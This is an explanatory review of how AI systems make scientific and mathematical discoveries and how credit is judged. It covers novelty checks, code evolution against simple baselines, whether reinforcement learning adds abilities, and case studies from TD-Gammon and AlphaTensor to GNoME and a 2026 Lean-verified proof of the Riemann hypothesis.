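| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |
| ARC's word-matching filter | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Several checks catch copies mainly because they reject nearly everything, and two avoid false alarms by rejecting little or nothing. CoI-Agent and ClaimNov do well at both catching copies and avoiding false alarms. ClaimNov, which Liu and colleagues designed, splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with earlier work. The difference between CoI-Agent and ClaimNov is too small to be sure of once the analysis accounts for proposals that come from the same paper. The researchers also had to choose the pass marks for ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second AI Scientist, and different pass marks would change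 the results for those systems.

Even an accurate check can pass mostly old ideas when new ones are rare. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are new. At ClaimNov's rates, the check would pass about 34 of the 990 old ideas and nearly all of the new ones. Fewer than a quarter of the roughly 44 ideas that passed would be new, and a person would still have to read them all.

The error rates would probably be higher in practice, because the checks in this study only had to recognise an earlier paper on a short list, while a real search has to find it among millions. The checks were also poor at identifying which paper had anticipated a particular claim. In 160 cases where a conference reviewer had named such a paper, ClaimNov's top match was the same one only 21% of the time, while taking the most similar paper on the list was right 37% of the time. Liu and colleagues tested most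 of these skills on papers that appeared after March 2026, because Sonnet 4.6's training data ended in January, and they would need newer papers to test a newer model.

Mathematics has larger indexes to search. For *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) built a program that looks for a theorem in two collections of 9.2 million and 8.07 million statements, one of which goes back to 1826. It also translates the theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and searches a library of Lean theorems. He tested the program on papers that their authors had withdrawn after learning that the results were already known.

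The translation into Lean sometimes changed the theorem while still passing the computer's checks, so the program could end up investigating the wrong statement. The larger obstacle was that the indexes didn't contain the older results that the withdrawn papers had repeated, most of which dated from before researchers began posting papers online. An empty search result is therefore better evidence that a question is unanswered if people began asking it last year than if a mathematician might have answered it in 1960.

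## How much of a result comes from the system, and how much from the people who set it up?

A new and correct result may still come more from the people who set up the program than from the program itself. They choose the problem, decide how to express it, write the prompt and the checking program, and sometimes add hints about which methods look promising. The last of the five conditions for a found solution is that the solution depends on the learned part of the system, which researchers can test by experiment.

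### Attribution by removal

The way to tell is to remove or replace one part of the set-up, keep everything else the same, and measure how much worse the result gets. That part may be the model, the search procedure, the hints in the prompt or the way people formulated the problem. In First Proof's June test, for example, ProofCouncil passed only one more problem out of ten than its main model did alone, at 27 times the cost.

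The loss from removing or weakening a part doesn't measure that part's share of the credit. Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 problems, but only 10 with a weaker model, 30 without hints and 55 with a simpler search. The losses are 50, 30 and 5, which add up to 85, more than the 60 problems it solved. This happens when parts depend on each other, as when only a good model can use the hints. Conversely, if two parts do the same job, removing either one alone doesn't lower the score, so both look useless even though the system needs one of them.

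### How code evolution works

Code evolution suits this kind of test because its parts are easy to swap. A standard example is circle packing, in which 26 circles must fit inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlapping, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *SHINKAEVOLVE*, describe an open-source system from the company Sakana AI that works as follows:

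1. People write a starting program, a prompt and a checker. The checker runs a program, confirms that the circles fit, and returns the sum of the radii as a score.
2. The system picks a parent program from an archive. It favours programs that score well and that it has seldom used as parents. It adds a few other programs as inspiration.
3. A language model receives these programs with their scores and writes a changed version.
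4. A filter compares the new program with those in the archive. If it is almost identical to one of them, a language model judges whether the difference matters, and the system discards trivial variants.
5. The checker scores the new program, the system stores it, and the cycle starts again.

The archive consists of several populations, called islands, which only occasionally exchange programs, so one early success can't take over the whole search. The procedure resembles Koza's genetic programming, except that a language model, rather than a random process, proposes the changes. The model doesn't change during a run, so any progress accumulates in the archive. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, whose code is not public, works broadly the same way.

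### Simple sampling against a purpose-built pipeline

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests how much the elaborate steps of code evolution add by replacing them with two much simpler methods. Random sampling uses the language model to generate about 2,000 separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling starts with a batch of 20 programs. The prompt for each program in the next batch then includes three working programs chosen at random from the previous batch. After ten batches, the process starts again from scratch. Neither method uses scores to decide which programs to build on.

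The researchers tested each method on nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's test set, with a budget of $20 per problem and the same prompts and models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because the experiments were expensive, so luck may have affected the count. Bias against it is less likely, because they adjusted its settings to improve its results, Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there. The simple methods also fell well short on one problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. Both found arrangements of 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402, but AlphaEvolve, probably with a much larger budget, had reached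 593.

The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. Sequential sampling beat a pipeline designed for machine-learning competitions in six of ten such competitions, and each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve in eight of ten programming contests. Both methods kept the language model and the human-written checker, so those two parts probably account for much of the performance in these tests.

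### Hints, formulations and noisy scores

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known result, suggests placing circles of different sizes at the corners and edges, and names a suitable optimisation tool. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that only described the task.

Six runs are too few to settle the size of the effect. Even if the hints made no difference, three of the four successes would fall in the runs with hints a fifth of the time. But the same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, which suggests that they suited the way one system behaves. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's writers saw ShinkaEvolve make mistakes and added advice to prevent them. If so, some of the human work was hidden in the prompt.

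The way people formulate a problem can matter even more. One of the nine problems concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each must stay at or above zero beyond some distance from the centre, and the aim is to make the product of the two distances as small as possible. Mathematicians had reached a product of 0.3523 with a function built from four standard terms. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods searched for better coefficients for those four terms, and all reached 0.3521.

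Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. This human change to the formulation improved the result roughly 20 times as much as the earlier search had. A change in formulation could also make results worse. When the researchers limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without the limit.

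These experiments show that a search limited to four terms could not make up for that restriction. But people fixed the formulation in advance, so the results don't rule out that a language model could have suggested the eight terms.

People also decide how carefully to score each candidate. Gideoni and colleagues had several systems design harnesses for solving competition mathematics problems, and tested each harness only three times on 30 questions. The winners were often just lucky, and their accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions. A hand-written majority vote, which asked the model the same question several times and took the most common answer, did better. When the researchers tested the most promising fifth of the randomly sampled harnesses more thoroughly before choosing one, the winner did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

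### When the search design did matter

In other experiments, the search procedure made a real difference. Lange and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, removing or replacing one part at a time. Always building on the original program gave the worst results. When the system always built on the current best program, results improved quickly and then stalled, but they kept improving under its usual mixed rule for choosing which programs to build on. Removing the filter for near-duplicates also made the results substantially worse.

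*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar system with a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, in three runs per version. For 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score. A basic evolutionary loop did not, nor did repeatedly prompting the model with the same starting program. For 26 circles, the basic loop needed more than twice as many attempts to match the full system. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that asks for several different programs in each request and varies the number according to recent progress. Over five runs per task, the paper likewise reported better and steadier results for the same money.

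These findings are easier to reconcile with the simple baselines than they first appear, because the comparisons differ in several ways:

- **The simple alternative.** In the ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve tests, the simplest version showed the model the same starting program every time, which may have tied it to a poor approach. Gideoni and colleagues' random sampling let the model write a whole program from scratch.
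- **The model.** Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much stronger than Qwen3-Coder-30B. A strong model may write a good program at the first attempt and leave less for the search to improve. However, Assumpção and colleagues found that their system's settings worked well with six different models.
- **The margin.** For 26 circles, ShinkaEvolve scored 2.63598 and sequential sampling 2.63590. The difference decides who holds a record, but both programs had found nearly all of the available improvement.

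The search design therefore seems to matter most for saving attempts, helping weaker models and gaining the last fraction of a point. The formulation limits how good a result any of the methods can reach.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Unlike code evolution, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, and researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In the usual method for mathematics and programming, the model tries each problem several times and gets a reward whenever a program confirms its final answer.

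The debate relies on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that almost always fails at a problem may already be able to produce the solution. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, it has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, the figure is about 23%.

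A made-up test with two problems shows how training can raise one measure and lower the other.

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models, known as base models, did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on the training problems from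 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but lowered it with 256.

Some of the base models' late successes could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the working for the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had answered 25 of the hardest correctly at least once, and for 24 of those, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, gave the same overall result.

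Copying from a stronger model had a different effect. Yue and colleagues examined a small model trained on long written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The small model did better than its base model however many attempts each was allowed, and its new ability clearly came from DeepSeek-R1.

### Why failed attempts teach nothing

The arithmetic of training explains much of this. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common method that compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

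advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose two of eight attempts at a problem are right and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. Subtracting the average reward, 0.25, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives each right attempt an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. (In practice, a tiny number added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero.) A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will fail all eight times in more than 99% of groups of eight.

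Cai and colleagues tried to fill this gap by adding a small amount of teaching to reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics tests, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while the version with teaching raised it by 9.8 points. Part of the credit for the wider range belongs to the teacher, because its solutions helped the models solve problems that their own attempts had not.

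This was less of an obstacle for AlphaZero. It had a limited number of legal moves to try, and any game between two copies of the program provided a useful training signal if it had a winner, however badly both had played.

### Longer training and combined skills

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. Cai and colleagues cite research in which longer, carefully controlled training did widen the range of problems that models could solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mainly improved how a model formatted its answers, and that sustained training added only a small gain in reasoning. The researchers also examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts.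 These problems were easy, so the result is weak evidence of what training might add on hard ones.

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of ordinary problems, joined so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. But these scores are averages over eight attempts, so the gain may come from greater reliability.

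Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the model can do before the training starts. Her experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 52718 into 27185 and then 57185. Qu taught small language models both operations separately, gave some of them examples of combinations, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. For one model, Qwen3-1.7B, the results on 150 new combinations were:

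| Combinations taught first | pass@1 before and after | pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| 300 examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

All three versions performed the single operations perfectly, but the first never produced a complete solution to the test problems. In the second, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) as well as in one attempt (pass@1), so it did more than favour solutions the model already found within 64 attempts.

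Another model, Gemma-3-1B, also failed every test combination before reinforcement learning, but solved 47.6% on the first attempt afterwards. Qu's records showed that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Training appears to have created an ability if the test allows 64 attempts, but to have strengthened an existing one if it allows many thousands. The experiment used small models and an artificial task, but it shows why both sides can report sound results.

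The distinction between ability and reliability also weakens in long tasks, because greater reliability on familiar steps can make a long solution practical for the first time. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it completes the task 60% of the time.

### Which solutions can a sample-and-check loop reach?

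Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, study the general case mathematically. They model discovery as a loop in which a system generates candidates, a checker accepts some, the system stores those, and training on the stored set changes what it generates next.

Their first limit is that the loop can find only solutions the system could generate at the start, provided retraining never gives probability to a candidate that had none. This follows almost directly from the assumption, so it is mainly useful for drawing attention to what could break the assumption, such as combining earlier solutions, exploring more widely or taking advice from people. The eight-term formulation is an example of such advice, because a search over four coefficients can't return a function that needs eight.

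Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice they are limited by how many attempts they can make. A proof with a one in 10^30 chance per attempt is practically out of reach.

Retraining can also stop a system from finding solutions it could once have found. If each round doubles the odds of generating an early success rather than a solution nobody has found yet, 20 rounds multiply those odds by about a million. The undiscovered solution's probability shrinks so fast that the system may never generate it, even if the loop runs forever. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that pulling each new version back towards a fixed starting distribution prevents this, though it doesn't add solutions that were missing from that distribution.

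As a search continues and correct new candidates become rarer, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong candidates has to become more accurate, or a growing share of what it accepts will be wrong. Similarly, novelty checks pass mostly old ideas when new ones are scarce. Computer-checked proofs largely avoid the problem of accepting wrong candidates, but laboratory tests and human opinions don't.

Each new discovery also takes more attempts than the last. If the chance of generating the jth most likely solution is proportional to 1/j^α, with α above 1, finding D different solutions takes a number of attempts proportional to D^α. With α = 2, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as many attempts. Avestimehr and colleagues stress that this law holds only for that pattern of probabilities. Their model also treats discoveries as separate items drawn from a fixed collection, so it can't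 represent a change in how people understand a problem, which may be people's most valuable contribution.

### A learning rule found by machine

In all the reinforcement learning described so far, people wrote the rule that turns rewards into changes in the parameters. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind automated much of that step. The team replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network and trained it in two nested loops. In the inner loop, many agents played video games, and the rule network used their actions, predictions and rewards to produce targets for them to learn from. In the outer loop, training adjusted the rule network so that agents using it would earn more reward.

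The agents also made some predictions whose meaning the researchers had not defined in advance. The rule network determined what these predictions should represent, which designers of such methods normally decide themselves.

The learning rule found by the search did better than all existing rules on a standard set of Atari games. It also outperformed several leading hand-designed rules on tests that had played no part in the search, so its advantage was not limited to the Atari games. The comparison also tests how much the learning rule contributes to the agents' performance, because it replaces the rule and measures the effect.

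People still supplied the games and their scoring, the design of the agents' networks, and the kinds of information the rule could receive and produce. Their choice of games mattered too, since a rule trained on a larger and more varied collection did better on unfamiliar tasks. People had also designed the reinforcement-learning method that the outer loop used to discover the new learning rule.

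## Which AI discoveries meet the standard?

In the 1990s, backgammon players changed some of their opening moves because of a trained program. Since then, people have credited AI with new Go moves, antennas, algorithms, materials and proofs. A convincing case must meet all five conditions for a found solution: nobody supplied the solution, nobody already knew it, an independent check confirms it, it does the intended task, and it depends on the learned part of the system.

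### Backgammon, Go and an antenna

Gerald Tesauro built the backgammon program, TD-Gammon, at IBM. Its network learned by self-play, correcting its estimates much as Samuel's draughts player did. After opening rolls such as 4-1, most experts used to leave a piece exposed on a valuable point and hope to cover it next turn. TD-Gammon instead separated its two rearmost pieces. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that players tested this move by playing the positions out many times, and that most of them switched to it. They had known the move for years, but TD-Gammon showed that it was better than they had thought.

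DeepMind's AlphaGo played the famous move 37 in March 2016, in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, placing a stone where professionals would hardly ever play. AlphaGo had first trained on human games, and the network from that stage estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play there, so imitation can't explain the choice. AlphaGo won the game, but that doesn't prove the move was the best one.

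In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites whose antennas looked like bent paper clips. A program had produced the shape by altering designs at random and keeping those that scored best in a simulator. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006) reported an efficiency of 93% for a pair of evolved antennas and 38% for a conventional pair. Nobody had drawn the shape, and engineers measured real antennas. The antenna meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, because the program was a hand-designed search with no trained part.

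### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example to run neural networks. In the product of two 2×2 matrices, each of the four entries is a sum of two products, so the schoolbook method needs eight multiplications. Strassen (1969), in *Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal*, did it with seven. Take the top right entry, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method calculates two products,

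P = a₁₁ × (b₁₂ − b₂₂) and Q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) × b₂₂,

and adds them. The unwanted term a₁₁b₂₂ cancels, which leaves the right answer. This saves nothing for one entry, but P also helps with the bottom right entry and Q with the top left. With enough sharing of this kind, seven products cover all four entries.

Strassen's method needs extra additions, but the usual count ignores them because each matrix entry can itself be a block of numbers, and multiplying large blocks takes far more work than adding them. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Applied repeatedly, a scheme that uses m multiplications for 4×4 matrices handles n×n matrices in a time that grows as n to the power log₄ m. The exponent is 2.807 for 49 multiplications, 2.792 for 48 and 2.777 for 47.

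With ordinary numbers, 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3, but swapping two blocks usually changes their product, so a scheme for blocks must keep the factors of every multiplication in order. Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that multiplies 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers in 48 multiplications, and Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. Both methods rely on swapping factors, so neither works on blocks. AI systems broke Strassen's record of 49 multiplications for schemes that work on blocks.

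DeepMind's AlphaTensor broke it first, for a special kind of arithmetic. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for a scheme into a game for one player:

1. The board is a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products the answer requires.
2. On each move, the player chooses one multiplication, and the program subtracts its contribution from the table.
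3. The game ends when every number in the table is zero. The moves then spell out a correct scheme, with one multiplication per move.
4. Every move costs a point, so a shorter scheme scores better.

AlphaTensor learned this game with a version of AlphaZero's method. It found a scheme with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Such arithmetic is useful for some calculations on bits. The scheme gives wrong answers for ordinary numbers, because leftover terms that appear twice vanish only modulo 2. AlphaTensor's best scheme for ordinary numbers needed 49 multiplications. Anyone can check a scheme by multiplying out its products and comparing the terms with the definition of matrix multiplication.

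Conventional search soon achieved similar results. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced AlphaTensor's scheme for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 multiplications to 95. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022) describes a search with no trained part. The search takes two products that share a factor, replaces them with a different pair that has the same sum, and repeats this at random until two products merge into one. Starting from the schoolbook method, it also reached 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices. AlphaTensor's discovery still meets the fifth condition because it depended on a trained network, but it is not evidence that the problem needed learning.

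In May 2025 Google DeepMind's code-evolution system AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), its language models rewrote a program that searches for such schemes by hill-climbing, rather than writing the scheme directly. The winning version took 15 successive changes. People had supplied a working program to start from and the test that scored it. Results on this type of problem got worse when the researchers used only a smaller language model, and when they removed the evolution. The discovery therefore depended on both the language models and the hand-written loop around them.

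The mathematicians Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) then improved the result in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, transforming AlphaEvolve's scheme into one whose coefficients are ordinary fractions. The new scheme works wherever division by 2 is possible, including for real numbers. A single use saves one multiplication in 49. Ten nested uses, enough for a matrix with a million rows, save about 19%, though the extra additions and memory traffic can easily cancel the gain on a real computer.

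AlphaEvolve's record is also better than its typical result. In a later study with the mathematician Terence Tao, it tried 67 problems, mostly rediscovering the best known solutions and improving on some of them, according to *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), a report in the Korean newspaper Dong-Ilbo.

Work on the exponent for very large matrices continues separately. OpenAI released a new bound in October 2026, at first only for complex numbers. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) notes that Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam have each extended it to every number system in which division works.

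### Discoveries that became ordinary code

Some AI discoveries now run inside software that has no trained part. DeepMind's AlphaDev searched for faster ways to sort very short lists, which programs do so often that a single instruction matters. It treated programming as a game in which each move adds one machine instruction and the reward depends on correctness and speed. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) reported in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* that AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers used 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark.

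The trick works because earlier steps have already ensured that B is no larger than C. The smallest of A, B and C must then be the smaller of A and B, so the program can skip an instruction that handles C. Developers added AlphaDev's routines to a standard library for the programming language C++. DeepMind reported that sorting was up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The library stores the routines as fixed lists of instructions, as it does other sorting routines, and doesn't include the trained network. Within months, Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster routine for three numbers in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023).

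AlphaEvolve found a rule for Google's data centres, where a scheduler must decide which machine gets each job. A machine with no free processors can't use its spare memory, so careless placement wastes capacity. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives each machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and prefers the highest. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 40 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1 and scores −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, where it uses both resources evenly.

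Novikov and colleagues reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve developed the rule on a simulator of past workloads, and Google tested it on later workloads before using it. The engineers preferred it to a trained network partly because they could read it, predict its behaviour and fix it. The rule is an ordinary heuristic that never changes with use, and someone who saw only the code would have no reason to suspect that a language model wrote it. It is less clear whether the rule was new to the world, because people have published scheduling rules for decades and its novelty matters little to Google.

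### Two claims that shrank

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site labelled a problem "open" only to mean that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

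The solutions were correct and answered the right questions, but they fail the second condition even in its weak form because GPT-5 had looked them up. It was still a useful literature search. Language models have since found their own solutions to Erdős problems. Physics World describes one problem that people had worked on for 60 years using Erdős's probability-based framing. The model used a different approach and produced a proof less than a page long.

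The dispute about GNoME is harder to settle. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reported 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable. A trained network estimated the energy of candidate crystals, a standard physics calculation checked the promising ones, and the results became new training data. "Stable" meant that no mixture of known competing compounds had a lower calculated energy. The calculation is independent of the network, but it can't show whether anybody can make the compound or would want to.

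In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Cheetham and Seshadri examined a sample of the stable structures and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the structures looked like small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "materials", which implies some use to chemists.

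Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticised a related project in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had reported making 41 new compounds, but Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that it had made none. One common problem was that the predictions ignored disorder. They gave each element its own places in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share places at random. A predicted "new" compound can therefore turn out to be an ordered version of a known disordered compound.

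DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its paper and that scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials (736, according to the paper). These matches support the energy predictions but are weak evidence that GNoME found the materials first. The critics' case is strongest against the headline number. They didn't show that the predictions are useless, and a long list of candidates can help chemists decide what to try. GNoME depends on its learned part, but its novelty and its success at the intended task are still disputed.

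### Open problems in 2026

If you draw n points on a sheet of paper, how many pairs can be exactly 1 cm apart? Nine points in a 3×3 grid with 1 cm spacing give 12 pairs. Large grids with a well-chosen spacing give slightly more pairs than any fixed multiple of n. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any positive δ the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed δ.

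A week later, researchers adapted the central technique and disproved another major conjecture, according to The Decoder. This is evidence that they understood the argument and that it contained something they hadn't been using. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician Tim Gowers noted that the model had drawn on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no person deserved credit for the solution itself. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so the model's use of it doesn't count against the result under the first condition.

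OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August and hundreds on 6 October, and named no human authors on either set. Each of the ten proofs meets the conditions, whatever OpenAI's overall success rate was. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that some of the October papers later needed correction or withdrawal, so each result in that release needs a separate check.

The October paper *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, whose proof came from an Anthropic model, refuted a conjecture about 3SUM as well as the one about shortest paths. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A program that sorts the list and sweeps through it from both ends needs about n² steps. Computer scientists had conjectured that nobody could lower the exponent, and had used this to argue that many other problems are hard too. The new exponent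 is 1.9992. For a million numbers, that would save about 1% of the steps if the two methods were otherwise equal, but they differ in other ways too.

The discovery is important because it refuted conjectures whose consequences experts must now reconsider. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof, which is an unusually thorough check because it requires more than reading the proof.

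### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread. A standard formula gives about 78,628 primes below a million, 130 more than the true number, 78,498. According to the hypothesis, the error for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 here. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on one vertical line, at ½. A zero at 0.9 would cause errors of roughly x^0.9.

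Before October 2026 nobody could rule out zeros arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's release that month included a proof that none lie beyond 7/8, which is called a quasi-Riemann result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

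**What Alpöge directed.** The starting point was a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, which settled a similar question in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there are at most ten solutions. The repeats, or multiplicity, make the bound strong. Mathematicians detect them by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

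Alpöge writes that he recognised one of OpenAI's results as Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity. He combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. That led them to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link in a chain would do the job of one repeat. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the note's timeline runs from OpenAI's release on 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks.

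Alpöge credits Claude with dozens of steps that astonished him. In one example he gives, Claude suggested handling primes up to X with a chain of √X lifts, which means a thousand lifts for X = 1,000,000. He says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics. For those parts he paraphrases a summary by Claude, and he warns that his account "might make zero sense".

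This note is the main evidence on who did what, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. But the account is hardly self-serving for a mathematician, and others read it similarly. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Quanta Magazine also judged that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model.

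An earlier attempt allows a rough comparison. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude worked on the hypothesis with little from people except encouragement. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but as a by-product it raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's mathematicians examined that result, and Claude and another employee wrote it out as a computer-checked proof. By November, Claude also had Alpöge's direction and a new idea from OpenAI's model, and the version of Claude may also have changed. The comparison is therefore consistent with Alpöge's guidance having mattered, but it can't isolate the effect of that guidance.

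### How people checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released no written paper, only 17 million lines in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs. A small program called the kernel goes through such a proof and rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms or from earlier steps. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

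1. The statement is right. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it before the proof existed.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several other checkers in different programming languages.

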